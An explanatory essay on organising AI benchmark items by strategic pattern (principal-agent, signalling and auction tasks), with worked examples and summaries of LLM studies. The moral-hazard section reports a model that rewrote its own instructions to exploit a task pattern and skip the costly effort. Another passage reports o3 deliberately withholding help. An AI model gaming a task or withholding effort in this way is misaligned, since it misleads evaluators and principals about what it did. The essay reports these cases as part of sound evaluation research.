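# Organising AI evaluation tasks by game-theoretic pattern instead of by domain

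## Benchmarks, domain labels and strategic patterns

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Benchmark builders usually group the questions by domain, the subject or industry in which a question is set, such as finance, medicine or law. They could instead group them by game-theoretic pattern, also called a strategic pattern. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which the result for one party depends on what others choose. A strategic pattern is the structure of one such decision: who the players are, what they can do, what they know, the order in which they move and what they gain.

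Grouping tasks by domain can separate questions that grouping by game-theoretic pattern would put together. Suppose a hospital pays a contractor to disinfect its wards. It can inspect the floors afterwards, but it cannot tell how carefully the contractor worked. Or suppose a user asks a software agent to search a thousand invoices for errors. The agent returns a list of five, and the user cannot tell whether it read the other invoices properly. The first question would be filed under healthcare and the second under software, but both are what economists call principal-agent problems, because the hospital and the user each need good work from a party whose effort they cannot observe.

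Two questions can both be labelled finance and have little else in common. One is when a company may record the revenue from a three-year contract. An accountant can answer this from the rulebook, and nobody else's choice affects the answer. Another is how much to bid for a block of bonds in a sealed auction, where the right bid depends on what the other bidders are likely to do.

### What the grouping of items decides

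*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a "phenomenon", usually an ability. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. An item is a single question or task. A sub-score is the score on a subset of the items, such as the percentage of chemistry questions a model gets right.

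The items in a benchmark are a small sample of those its builders could have written, so how they choose them matters. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 12.3% took their items only from data already at hand, while 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items. They give the example of an exam that forbids calculators. Its writers pick numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark that reuses the exam's questions cannot predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

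A filing system affects this choice because builders tend to count what they have labels for. Suppose a benchmark has 100 finance items, 95 on accounting rules and five on bidding. A model that gets every accounting item right and every bidding item wrong scores 95% on finance, which would badly mislead a bank that wants a model to bid in auctions. Filing by pattern can hide uneven coverage of domains in the same way. If 95 of 100 principal-agent items concern employment contracts, the sub-score is weak evidence of how a model handles principal-agent problems involving surgeons.

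Some domain labels pick out real differences. NIST's *New Report*, in which the US standards agency summarises its 2026 guidance on the statistics of AI testing, estimates the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from the answers of 22 models. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, a difference that an overall score would hide. Other labels group different kinds of question together. The same models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task is word problems about small tables of data, and the other is judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on any one question, but their results varied more between questions, which suggests that the task mixes easy and hard kinds of question.

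Grouping also affects what readers conclude about untested tasks. NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the share of correct answers on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the share a model would get right across all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most readers want to know generalized accuracy, which depends on what counts as similar. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is always an inference about capability and that evaluators seldom state the theory behind it. Their example is MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where a single question may require factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning. A finance sub-score rests on the theory that finance items have enough in common for success on some to predict success on others. A principal-agent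 sub-score rests on the rival theory that principal-agent items have this in common, which equally needs evidence.

### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation with players, actions, information, an order of moves and payoffs. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest form as Γ = (N, {Aᵢ}, {uᵢ}), where N is the set of players, Aᵢ the actions open to player i, and uᵢ the payoff to player i for each combination of actions. This form is enough when everyone moves at once and knows all the payoffs. A sequential game also needs an order of moves, because one player sees the other's move before choosing. A signalling game also needs to specify who knows what, because one player has private information that the other must infer from the first player's actions.

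The most familiar example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best response whatever the other player does. Many games have no dominant strategy. For example, in a sealed auction where the winner pays their own bid, someone who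 values the bonds at 100 should bid just over 60 if a rival bids 60, and just over 80 if the rival bids 80.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In symbols, Uᵢ(σᵢ\*, σ₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ\*) for every player i and every alternative σᵢ, where Uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, σᵢ\* is player i's equilibrium strategy and σ₋ᵢ\* is everyone else's. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who switched alone to cooperating would drop from a payoff of 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation would give both players 3, but either could then gain by defecting.

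In a prisoner's dilemma, the order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) state the condition as T > R > P > S: the payoff for defecting on a cooperator (T) is higher than for mutual cooperation (R), which is higher than for mutual defection (P), which is higher than for cooperating with a defector (S). Their version uses 7, 5, 3 and 2 and presents the choice as one between a green and a blue project. The payoffs and the cover story (the wording and setting in which a pattern is presented) differ from the textbook version, but the pattern is the same.

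What players know can change the strategic pattern even when the payoffs stay the same. If two players both know they will play ten rounds, each should defect in the tenth because no round follows it. Their choices in the ninth then cannot affect the tenth, so each should defect in the ninth as well, and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, requires a known last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tells models that they will play ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses the same payoffs over 15 rounds but does not tell models when the game will end, so they cannot reason back from a final round.

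Equilibrium play is also an unreliable guide to which strategy scores best against a particular opponent. Suppose the opponent in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. A player who always defects, which is the equilibrium strategy, scores 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14. Always cooperating scores 30, and cooperating nine times before defecting in the last round scores 32. A benchmark that marked answers by their match with equilibrium would give full marks to constant defection, even though it has the lowest score of the three.

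### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, while its propensity is what it tends to choose among the options it is able to take. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so its allocations are worse than the best ones it could produce.

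They also express the distinction mathematically. For a capability, the chance of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain range. One of their items offers a choice of $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A model that is too cautious takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, even if both can calculate the averages.

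Evaluators already treat capability and propensity as separate subjects. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments, deals mainly with capability tests and excludes propensity tests. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice calls for developers to examine propensities as well. The two are hard to separate in strategic tasks, because a single move in the Prisoner's Dilemma can have several explanations.

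A model may cooperate because it has misread the payoffs. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) swapped the two action names in the payoff table, so that "cooperate" became the move that gains at the other player's expense. Two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, still opened with "cooperate" in all 20 runs of each test, as they had with the normal table. The reasoning Ong quotes includes the standard advice to start by cooperating. When Ong replaced the familiar names with X and Y, GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, chose Y in 5% of runs with the normal payoffs and in 100% with the swapped ones.

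In the swapped table, "cooperate" is the dominant strategy in a single round, so a scorer who looked only for the equilibrium move would have marked these models correct even though their answers were not based on the table.

A model may also cooperate because it gives weight to the other player's payoff. Suppose a player values each of the other's points at w of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting 5, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting 1 + w, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 1/4. Cooperation is therefore the dominant strategy when w is above 2/3, and a model that chooses it has not miscalculated. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) measured preferences directly and found that three models weighted their own and a partner's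 payoff about equally, which puts w near 1. In games the same models gave the partner less weight, so a propensity measured in one setting may not carry over to another.

One way to rule out misreading is to add a game in which cooperating is the dominant strategy, as de Melo and colleagues did with the harmony game. Three older models cooperated in it only about 60% of the time, while three later ones, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, always did. Yet the later models differed in the last of 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a counterpart with a generous strategy. Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice varied with the counterpart's reputation and facial expression. The researchers concede that the harmony game is an easy check. But the last round is not much harder, since a model only has to notice that no further round follows, so a difference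 in propensity seems a likelier explanation than misreading.

Defection is just as ambiguous. Affonso tested 25 models and found that cooperation rates in Prisoner's Dilemma games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the models scored similarly on coordination and depth of strategic reasoning. Affonso concludes that the models are similarly competent but differ in disposition. The comparison is flawed because the smaller models also played one another, while the frontier models met only scripted opponents. This cannot account for most of the gap, because after an opponent had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%. We still can't tell from these figures why GPT-5 Nano defects. It may work out the dominant strategy each time, or it may have a fixed habit that happens to match that strategy.

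Reading a model's reasoning can help explain its score, though a stated reason may be a rationalisation. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), which studies tasks where a model loses nothing by helping others, OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. GPT-4.1-mini would look just as unhelpful from scores alone, but it showed almost no sign of deliberate withholding and did badly because it lacked the competence.

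### Three ways of organising, three disputes

Organising by structure groups items with the same strategic pattern, even when their stories differ. Affonso, for example, sorts 38 games into eight categories, including trust, negotiation and coordination. Organising by industry groups items that resemble the work of the same kind of organisation, such as a bank, a hospital or a law firm. Organising by measured demands means rating every item for how much of each ability it requires, then grouping items with similar ratings.

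Supporters of these methods disagree on three questions. The first is whether a real situation has a single pattern, since a hospital's dealings with a contractor may involve hidden effort, bargaining and reputation at once. The second is whether a pattern requires the same ability in every domain, so that a model that can handle hidden effort among cleaners could also handle it among software agents. The third is whether any test can separate strategic ability from domain knowledge, since a bidder that knows nothing about bonds will bid badly for them, however well it understands auctions.

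## How principal-agent, signalling and mechanism-design tasks work

Principal-agent, signalling and mechanism-design problems all arise because one party knows something that another does not. A principal cannot see how hard an agent works. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but the applicant may be able to show it by doing something difficult. An auction designer has to choose the rules without knowing what the goods are worth to the bidders. Economists have exact solutions to simple versions of these problems, so evaluators can turn those versions into questions with definite answers.

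### Principal-agent problems with hidden effort

In a principal-agent problem, the principal wants some work done and the agent does it. Here the hospital is the principal and its cleaning contractor is the agent. A month counts as a success if no infection spreads on the wards, which has a probability of 0.8 if the contractor cleans carefully and 0.4 if it does not. Careful cleaning costs the contractor an extra 6, and a success is worth 100 to the hospital. The hospital can see whether an infection spread but not how the contractor worked, so it can tie pay only to the result. It also cannot fine the contractor. Economists call this restriction limited liability.

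A flat fee would not buy careful cleaning, because the contractor would collect the same fee and save 6 by being careless. This is moral hazard: someone whose actions are hidden has a reason to act against the interests of the party paying for them. The hospital can counter it with a bonus, b, for each successful month. The contractor then expects 0.8b − 6 from careful work and 0.4b from careless work, so it will be careful if

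0.8b − 6 ≥ 0.4b, which means b ≥ 15.

This condition is an incentive-compatibility constraint, which ensures that a self-interested agent would choose the action the principal wants. The contract must also satisfy a participation constraint, which means that the agent does at least as well by accepting as by refusing. A bonus of 15 satisfies the participation constraint, since the contractor expects 12 in pay for 6 of effort. At exactly 15, the contractor gains equally from careful and careless work, and economists usually assume that it then does what the principal prefers.

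With the bonus, the hospital gets 80 in expected value, pays 12 on average and keeps 68. Without it, the hospital pays nothing and keeps 40, so the correct answer is to offer 15. If the hospital could watch the cleaning, it could pay 6 for careful work and keep 74. If it could impose fines, it could also keep 74 by paying 9 for a success and charging 6 for a failure. The contractor therefore makes its profit of 6 only because its effort is hidden and its liability is limited.

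If a success were worth only 20, the hospital should offer no bonus. Careful cleaning would still be worth doing, since it would add 8 in expected value and cost 6, but the hospital would keep 16 − 12 = 4 with the bonus and 8 without it. By changing this one number, an evaluator can detect a model that has only memorised the advice to pay for performance.

Intuition becomes less reliable when there are more possible outcomes. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. An agent who makes no effort always produces 0. Effort that costs the agent 1 produces 1 or 7 with equal probability, and effort that costs 2 produces 7 with a probability of 5/6 and 1 otherwise. The best contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the others, which leaves the principal with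 3.5 on average. Paying the agent a fixed share of the value leaves the principal with at most 3 on average. In some larger problems, the best contract pays less for a better outcome. An answer key therefore has to be calculated by finding the cheapest contract that induces each action, then choosing the action that leaves the principal with the most.

The same problem arises when a user pays a software agent to check invoices. Suppose the agent's owner can run a strong model, which finds all the errors with probability 0.8, or a cheap one, which does so with probability 0.4. The strong model costs 6 more to run, and the user can only see whether errors turn up later. The smallest bonus that gives the owner enough reason to run the strong model is again 15.

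Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse a richer version in which the agent chooses both a model and how many tokens to spend. Tokens are the pieces of text that suppliers usually charge for. Paying by the token creates moral hazard, since the agent earns more by writing at length and can save money by quietly using a weaker model. In their contract, the user instead pays the agent a share of the output's value. If the cheap model becomes worth running at a lower share than the expensive one, the agent does nothing at very low shares, uses the cheap model at moderate shares and may switch abruptly to the expensive model above a threshold. In simulations based on the accuracy of real models, simple learning algorithms settled on contracts close to the predicted ones. These results support the theory but do not test whether a language model could work out the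 contract itself.

### Tests of models as agents

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) puts models in the position of the worker. In its Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, two models each have a case with several options, one of which is unsafe. Neither can identify the unsafe option in its own case. Each can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and lose another 0.10 to learn which option is unsafe in the other's case. A model that learns this can then post a warning before both make their final choices.

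In one experiment, Malenfant isolated the incentive by scripting the partner so that paying for the information always led to a team reward of 1, while answering the easy question never did. He varied the model's share of that reward, α, and the cost of the information, k. Paying gives the model α − k and the easy question gives it 0.35, so a model that maximises only its own payoff should pay when α is above 0.35 + k, which is 0.45 when k is 0.10.

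GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely. Across nine costs, the share at which it began to pay differed from the predicted share by 0.013 on average. It never paid when its share was 0.05 below the predicted level and always paid when its share was 0.05 above it. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so it had not misunderstood the game. In its stated reasons, it sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to protecting the partner. The difference between the two models looks like one of propensity, in the previous section's terms.

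Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to classify. Its average error was only 0.030, which suggests that it too followed the incentive. But it paid in 46.3% of all the decisions where paying lowered its payoff, compared with 14.8% of those just below the threshold. It must therefore have paid more often in some cases where the loss was greater, which a self-interested player would not do. A score based on the threshold alone would not show this pattern.

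Results differed in the full game, where the partner was another model. GPT-5.6 Sol's team always succeeded, Claude Opus 4.8's succeeded 78% of the time and Fable 5's never did. Eleven of the 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, succeeded less than 2% of the time, though some failed mainly because they didn't reply in the required format.

A model could succeed without buying and sharing the information. When Malenfant let models revise their own instructions after seeing their scores, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 went from 22% success to 100% but almost stopped buying information. Its revised instructions relied on a pattern in the task: the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the revised instructions succeeded only 12.5% of the time, while the original ones succeeded 89% of the time. An evaluator who wants to measure costly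 effort has to record whether the effort took place, as well as the final result.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies delegation when the agent faces an opponent. Its benchmark has 10,298 items in six domains, including bargaining and financial advice. Some items test whether a model leaks information that could hurt its principal, such as a tenant's maximum budget. A second model, which has not seen the private information, tries to reconstruct it from the reply, and a judge scores how much it recovered. Other items include planted misleading material and test whether the model still makes the decision that the genuine evidence supports.

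Claude Opus 4.8 had a leakage score of 11% and GPT-5.5 had one of 19%, where 100% means the opponent recovered everything. They made the right decision despite manipulation 88% and 84% of the time, respectively. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B leaked 37%. Training it against an opponent cut this to 6% and slightly improved its performance on the tasks, so the drop in leakage didn't come from the model simply becoming unhelpful. Training another small model on school mathematics improved its mathematics but made it worse at both kinds of loyalty item.

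Huang and colleagues draw on principal-agent theory, but their items contain no moral hazard. The model has no payoff of its own, no effort it would prefer to avoid and no contract to respond to. If the model leaks a fact, it may have failed to see how the opponent could use that fact, which is a different failing from working less because the pay is too low. An evaluator who grouped these items with the contractor problem under "principal-agent" would get a sub-score that mixed the two failings.

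### Signalling ability through a costly act

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor Markets* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) distinguishes moral hazard from adverse selection. In moral hazard, a client cannot see an agent's actions, as when a lawyer overcharges for hours that the client cannot check. In adverse selection, the client cannot see the agent's type, such as the ability of a new software engineer.

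Adverse selection can drive good workers out of a market. Suppose half of all applicants are worth 100 to an employer and half are worth 60, but employers cannot tell them apart. Employers competing for staff will pay everyone the average, 80. If the better workers can earn 90 elsewhere, they will leave, and the wage will fall to 60. The economist George Akerlof called this a market for lemons, after the American term for a bad used car. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the idea to public directories of AI agents, which list the skills agents advertise but not how reliable the agents are.

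One remedy is signalling, in which the better workers do something that would cost the others too much to copy. In the standard example, from the economist Michael Spence, they study. Suppose a course adds nothing to anyone's output, and each year of it costs the better workers 10 in time and effort and the others 25. Employers pay 100 to anyone who has completed n years and 60 to everyone else. The less productive workers will stay away if

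100 − 25n ≤ 60, which means n ≥ 1.6.

The more productive workers will enrol if

100 − 10n ≥ 60, which means n ≤ 4.

Any requirement between 1.6 and 4 years therefore separates the two types. With a three-year course, a productive worker ends up with 70 instead of 60. A less productive worker who enrolled would end up with 25, so they are better off accepting 60. Employers can infer a worker's type from the qualification even though the course taught nothing useful.

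Separation depends on the difference in costs between the two types. If a year cost both types 10, the course would have to last at least four years to deter the less productive and at most four to attract the others, so no length would give both a clear reason to behave differently. Economists call the requirement that costs differ in this way a single-crossing condition.

Even when the condition holds, separation may not happen. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026), a version of Spence's model has both a separating equilibrium and a pooling one, in which everyone behaves alike. In this example, employers could ignore qualifications and pay everyone 80, and nobody would have a reason to study. Productive workers may even prefer this, since a three-year course leaves them with only 70. An item about what wage employers will pay therefore has no single answer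 unless it specifies the equilibrium. Asking which course lengths can separate the workers avoids this problem.

The same example applies to a directory of AI agents. Suppose a batch of work is worth 100 to a buyer if a reliable agent does it and 60 if an unreliable one does. The directory gives a badge to agents that complete n rounds of unpaid trials. Each round costs the owner of a reliable agent 10 in computing and the owner of an unreliable one 25, because the unreliable agent needs more attempts. Again, n must be between 1.6 and 4, so two or three rounds would work.

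A refund guarantee has a different answer because the refund goes to the buyer, whereas study costs the worker and benefits nobody. Suppose sellers promise to refund r for each failed job, and reliable agents fail 10 jobs in a batch while unreliable ones fail 25. Competing buyers who expect 10 failures will pay 100 + 10r. An unreliable agent offering the same guarantee would keep 100 + 10r − 25r, or 100 − 15r, so the refund must be at least 2.67 to deter it. There is no upper limit, because a reliable agent keeps 100 whatever the refund. A writer who replaces trials with refunds and treats this as only a change of cover story will therefore have a wrong answer key.

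Signals can also stop working when they become easier to send. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) examines an online labour market in which workers write proposals to win jobs. Before language models could write these proposals, the signals in them predicted workers' effort and whether they would complete the job. Afterwards they predicted neither, and employers stopped valuing them. Signalling theory predicts this result when a signal becomes easy for everyone to send. The before-and-after comparison cannot show how much worse hiring became, so the paper estimates this with a model of the market.

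### Tests of models that send messages

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send. Such messages can still carry information if the interests of the sender and receiver are close enough. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a client, who then chooses a number. The client wants to match the true number, while the adviser wants the client to choose one that is higher by a fixed amount, b.

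If the client believed the adviser's exact figure, the adviser would have a reason to exaggerate, so in equilibrium the adviser reveals only a range. When b is 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two ranges, 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1, and the client responds with their midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 wants the client to choose 0.38, which is halfway between the midpoints, so the adviser gains nothing by naming the wrong range.

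None of the eight models played this way unprompted. They typically stated the true number plus b, which reveals the true number to a client who knows to subtract b. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, their messages scored 0.82 on average when b was 0.12, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the size of b. The other four models almost never did.

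The unprompted answers should not be marked as strategic failures, because full disclosure served the sender better in this test than the equilibrium ranges would have. The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned to undo each model's exaggeration. Against it, the sender's loss from full disclosure was b², or 0.0144 when b was 0.12, while the loss from the equilibrium ranges would have been about 0.050. The researchers acknowledge this and conclude that the models had the capability but no propensity to use it, in a setting where using it would have increased their loss. The evidence of capability is also limited, because the formula for the ranges is standard and the models may have recalled it. When the researchers suggested an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the correct ones with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

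The study also shows how easily a scoring program can hide a model's ability. The original program took the first number in each message as the sender's estimate, so it read "Interval 7" as the number 7. In one condition, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-range equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the program scored it as using only two ranges.

Answer keys can also be wrong. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* includes a bluffing game in which players claim a value at least as high as their true one, and others may challenge the claim. A correct challenge earns 4 and a mistaken one loses 2, so challenging breaks even when a third of claims are bluffs. An earlier version of the paper derived its target from payoffs that did not match the game the models played.

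In another kind of game, Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a rule for disclosing information before learning the facts. Suppose 30% of a seller's products are good, and customers buy a product only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. With no information they buy nothing, and with full information they buy 30% of the products. The seller does best by committing to a test that passes every good product and three in seven bad ones. Then 60% of products pass and half of those are good, so customers buy every product that passes.

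*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) built on this theory to test how far models could shift another model's stance on debate topics. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted it further, and training brought a small Llama model close to the larger ones. In the training set-up, however, the sender learns the facts before it writes and nothing binds it to a rule, which makes the task closer to cheap talk. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models on 62 persuasion problems with known theoretical answers. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 came close enough to those answers to qualify for the main experiment.

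Messages are free in all these tests, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a model could solve Spence's problem, where the solver has to work out which type of worker would find an expensive act worthwhile.

### Bidding in an auction and designing one

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's messages into an outcome. In an auction, the messages are bids and the outcome is who wins and what they pay. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes the field's shared framework, in which a principal chooses the rules of the game, the agents choose their strategies, and the principal judges the rules by the result.

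The best-known example is the sealed second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the goods are worth 100 to a bidder. The table shows the bidder's profit from three bids, depending on the highest rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | Bid 90 | Bid 100 | Bid 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80** | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **95** | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **105** | 0 | 0 | −5 |

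Bidding 100 is at least as good as the alternatives in every row, and the same holds for truthful bidding in general. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay. Bidding below the true value can change the result only by losing an auction that would have been profitable, and bidding above it only by winning one at a loss. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, and economists call a mechanism with this property dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or strategy-proof.

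The correct bid in an auction task depends on the payment rule. Suppose there are five bidders, and each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. In equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 100 bids 80 if the winner pays their own bid, 100 if the winner pays the second-highest bid and 133 if the winner pays the third-highest. Three tasks could therefore differ by a single word and have these three answers. Changing the domain need not change the answer. If hospital departments bid from their budgets for a spare evening in an operating theatre, and the winner pays the second-highest bid, a department that values the evening at 100 should still bid 100.

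Designing an auction is a different task from bidding in one. In a second-price auction with two bidders, whose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the seller earns 33.3 on average. Setting a minimum price of 50 raises this to 41.7, but a quarter of the time both values are below 50 and the item goes unsold. The minimum therefore suits a seller who wants revenue, but not a hospital that is auctioning operating-theatre time and wants the theatre used. The bidders should bid their true values in both cases, so a model could answer every bidding question correctly without knowing which rules to choose.

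Some researchers have given language models the designer's role. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), one model can add rules to the instructions of the models playing a game, or change how they communicate. It cannot change the payoffs, so its task is narrower than choosing how an auction charges the winner.

### Tests of models as bidders and applicants

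*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, updated 2026) compares five models with human bidders in seven kinds of auction. In second-price auctions, people usually bid above their value for the item. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid as people do, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid below their value. GPT-5-mini, the one reasoning model, bid almost exactly its value. Most of these models are now old, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what current models can do.

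The wording of the rules also affected the bids. In a clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and a bidder's best strategy is to stay in until the price reaches the bidder's value. Describing a sealed second-price auction in these terms made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid more truthfully, even though the incentives were the same. Gemini did not improve, but its bids were already close to truthful in that format.

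*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) offers an explanation for the low bids. It draws on 21,990 plans that models wrote before bidding in various auctions. In sealed second-price auctions, the most common plan was to bid just below one's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bid. Only three plans across all the auctions mentioned anything like the idea that a truthful bid cannot lose money. Stated plans can be rationalisations, but these match the underbidding that Shah and colleagues observed. They suggest that the models recognised an auction and applied a familiar rule without checking what the winner would pay.

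Some mechanisms allocate places without money. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tests several that match people to jobs, schools or nurseries. In deferred acceptance, each applicant applies to their first choice. Each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until nobody has a new application to make. The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and place would both rather have each other than the match they got. Applicants cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, because applying to a favourite first never harms their chances elsewhere.

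Models that used these mechanisms generally reached more stable and efficient matches than models that negotiated freely. They also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in similar experiments. Top trading cycles, in which applicants swap places in rings, guarantees that truthful reporting is the best strategy. But truthful reports were sometimes at least as common under a modified version of deferred acceptance that aims for more efficient matches and lacks this guarantee.

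High rates of truth-telling are therefore weak evidence that a model understands a mechanism. The model may have worked out that lying cannot help, or it may just report its preferences when asked. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations with an item in which a particular lie would clearly benefit the model, though a model that still told the truth might prefer honesty.

### Operations the patterns share and those they do not

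In each worked example, the solver checks that the intended action is at least as good for the person taking it as their best alternative. For the contractor, this means comparing 0.8b − 6 with 0.4b; for the less productive worker, 60 with 100 − 25n; and for the bidder, a truthful bid with every other bid. The solver also has to keep track of who knows what. For example, the hospital cannot observe whether the contractor cleans carefully, so a contract that paid for careful cleaning would be useless.

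The solver must infer different things in different patterns. In the hidden-effort problem, the principal works out from the contract how hard the agent will try. Reasoning back from the result can mislead. If the bonus is above 15, the contractor does better by being careful, so bad luck is the likelier explanation for a bad month. A hospital that looked only at the result might blame carelessness, because failure is three times as likely after careless cleaning as after careful cleaning. The hospital should withhold the bonus even when bad luck is the likelier explanation, because a contractor who expected to receive it anyway would have no reason to be careful.

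A signalling problem requires inferring a person's type from an action they chose. An employer who sees a three-year qualification has to work out what type of applicant would have found it worthwhile. The employer also has to infer something about applicants without the qualification, since not taking the course reveals their type too.

A designer has to predict how people will respond to rules that nobody has used yet. Choosing a minimum price meant working out what bidders with every possible value would do, with and without the minimum, and then comparing the results against a goal. Bidding in a second-price auction is much easier, since the best bid is the same whatever the rivals do. When winners pay their own bid, a bidder has to anticipate the rivals' bids, but only under the rules already in force, while a designer has to predict bids under every set of rules being compared. A "mechanism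 design" sub-score that mixed bidding items with designing items would therefore be hard to interpret.

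## The case for organising by strategic structure

The cleaning contractor and the invoice-checking agent both needed a bonus of 15, because effort had the same cost and the same effect on the chance of success in both cases. People who want to organise benchmarks by structure think such overlaps are common. Maloo (2026) argues in *KWBench*, a benchmark of professional tasks, that a principal-agent problem in sales and one in clinical pharmacy "require the same recognition step", despite drawing on different domain knowledge. If that is right, a benchmark organised by industry may test one skill many times under different names and never test another.

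Supporters make four arguments for organising tasks by strategic structure. Evaluation builders can list the possible structures and see which ones they have missed. They can often calculate the right answer, and they can turn one structure into many new questions. When a model fails, they can look for the step in its reasoning that went wrong, which is more useful than learning that the model is weak in a domain such as finance.

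### Listing every game of one kind

The argument about gaps works best for games with two players who have two actions each. Such a game has four outcomes. Suppose each player ranks them from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with no ties. A player can do this in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible pairs of rankings.

Many of these 576 games are the same game with different labels. Swapping the two rows of a payoff table only renames the row player's actions, and swapping the columns only renames the column player's. Each game therefore appears in four versions, which leaves 576 ÷ 4 = 144 games. Twelve of them are symmetric, meaning that exchanging the players changes nothing. The other 132 form 66 mirror-image pairs. Counting each pair once gives 66 + 12 = 78 games.

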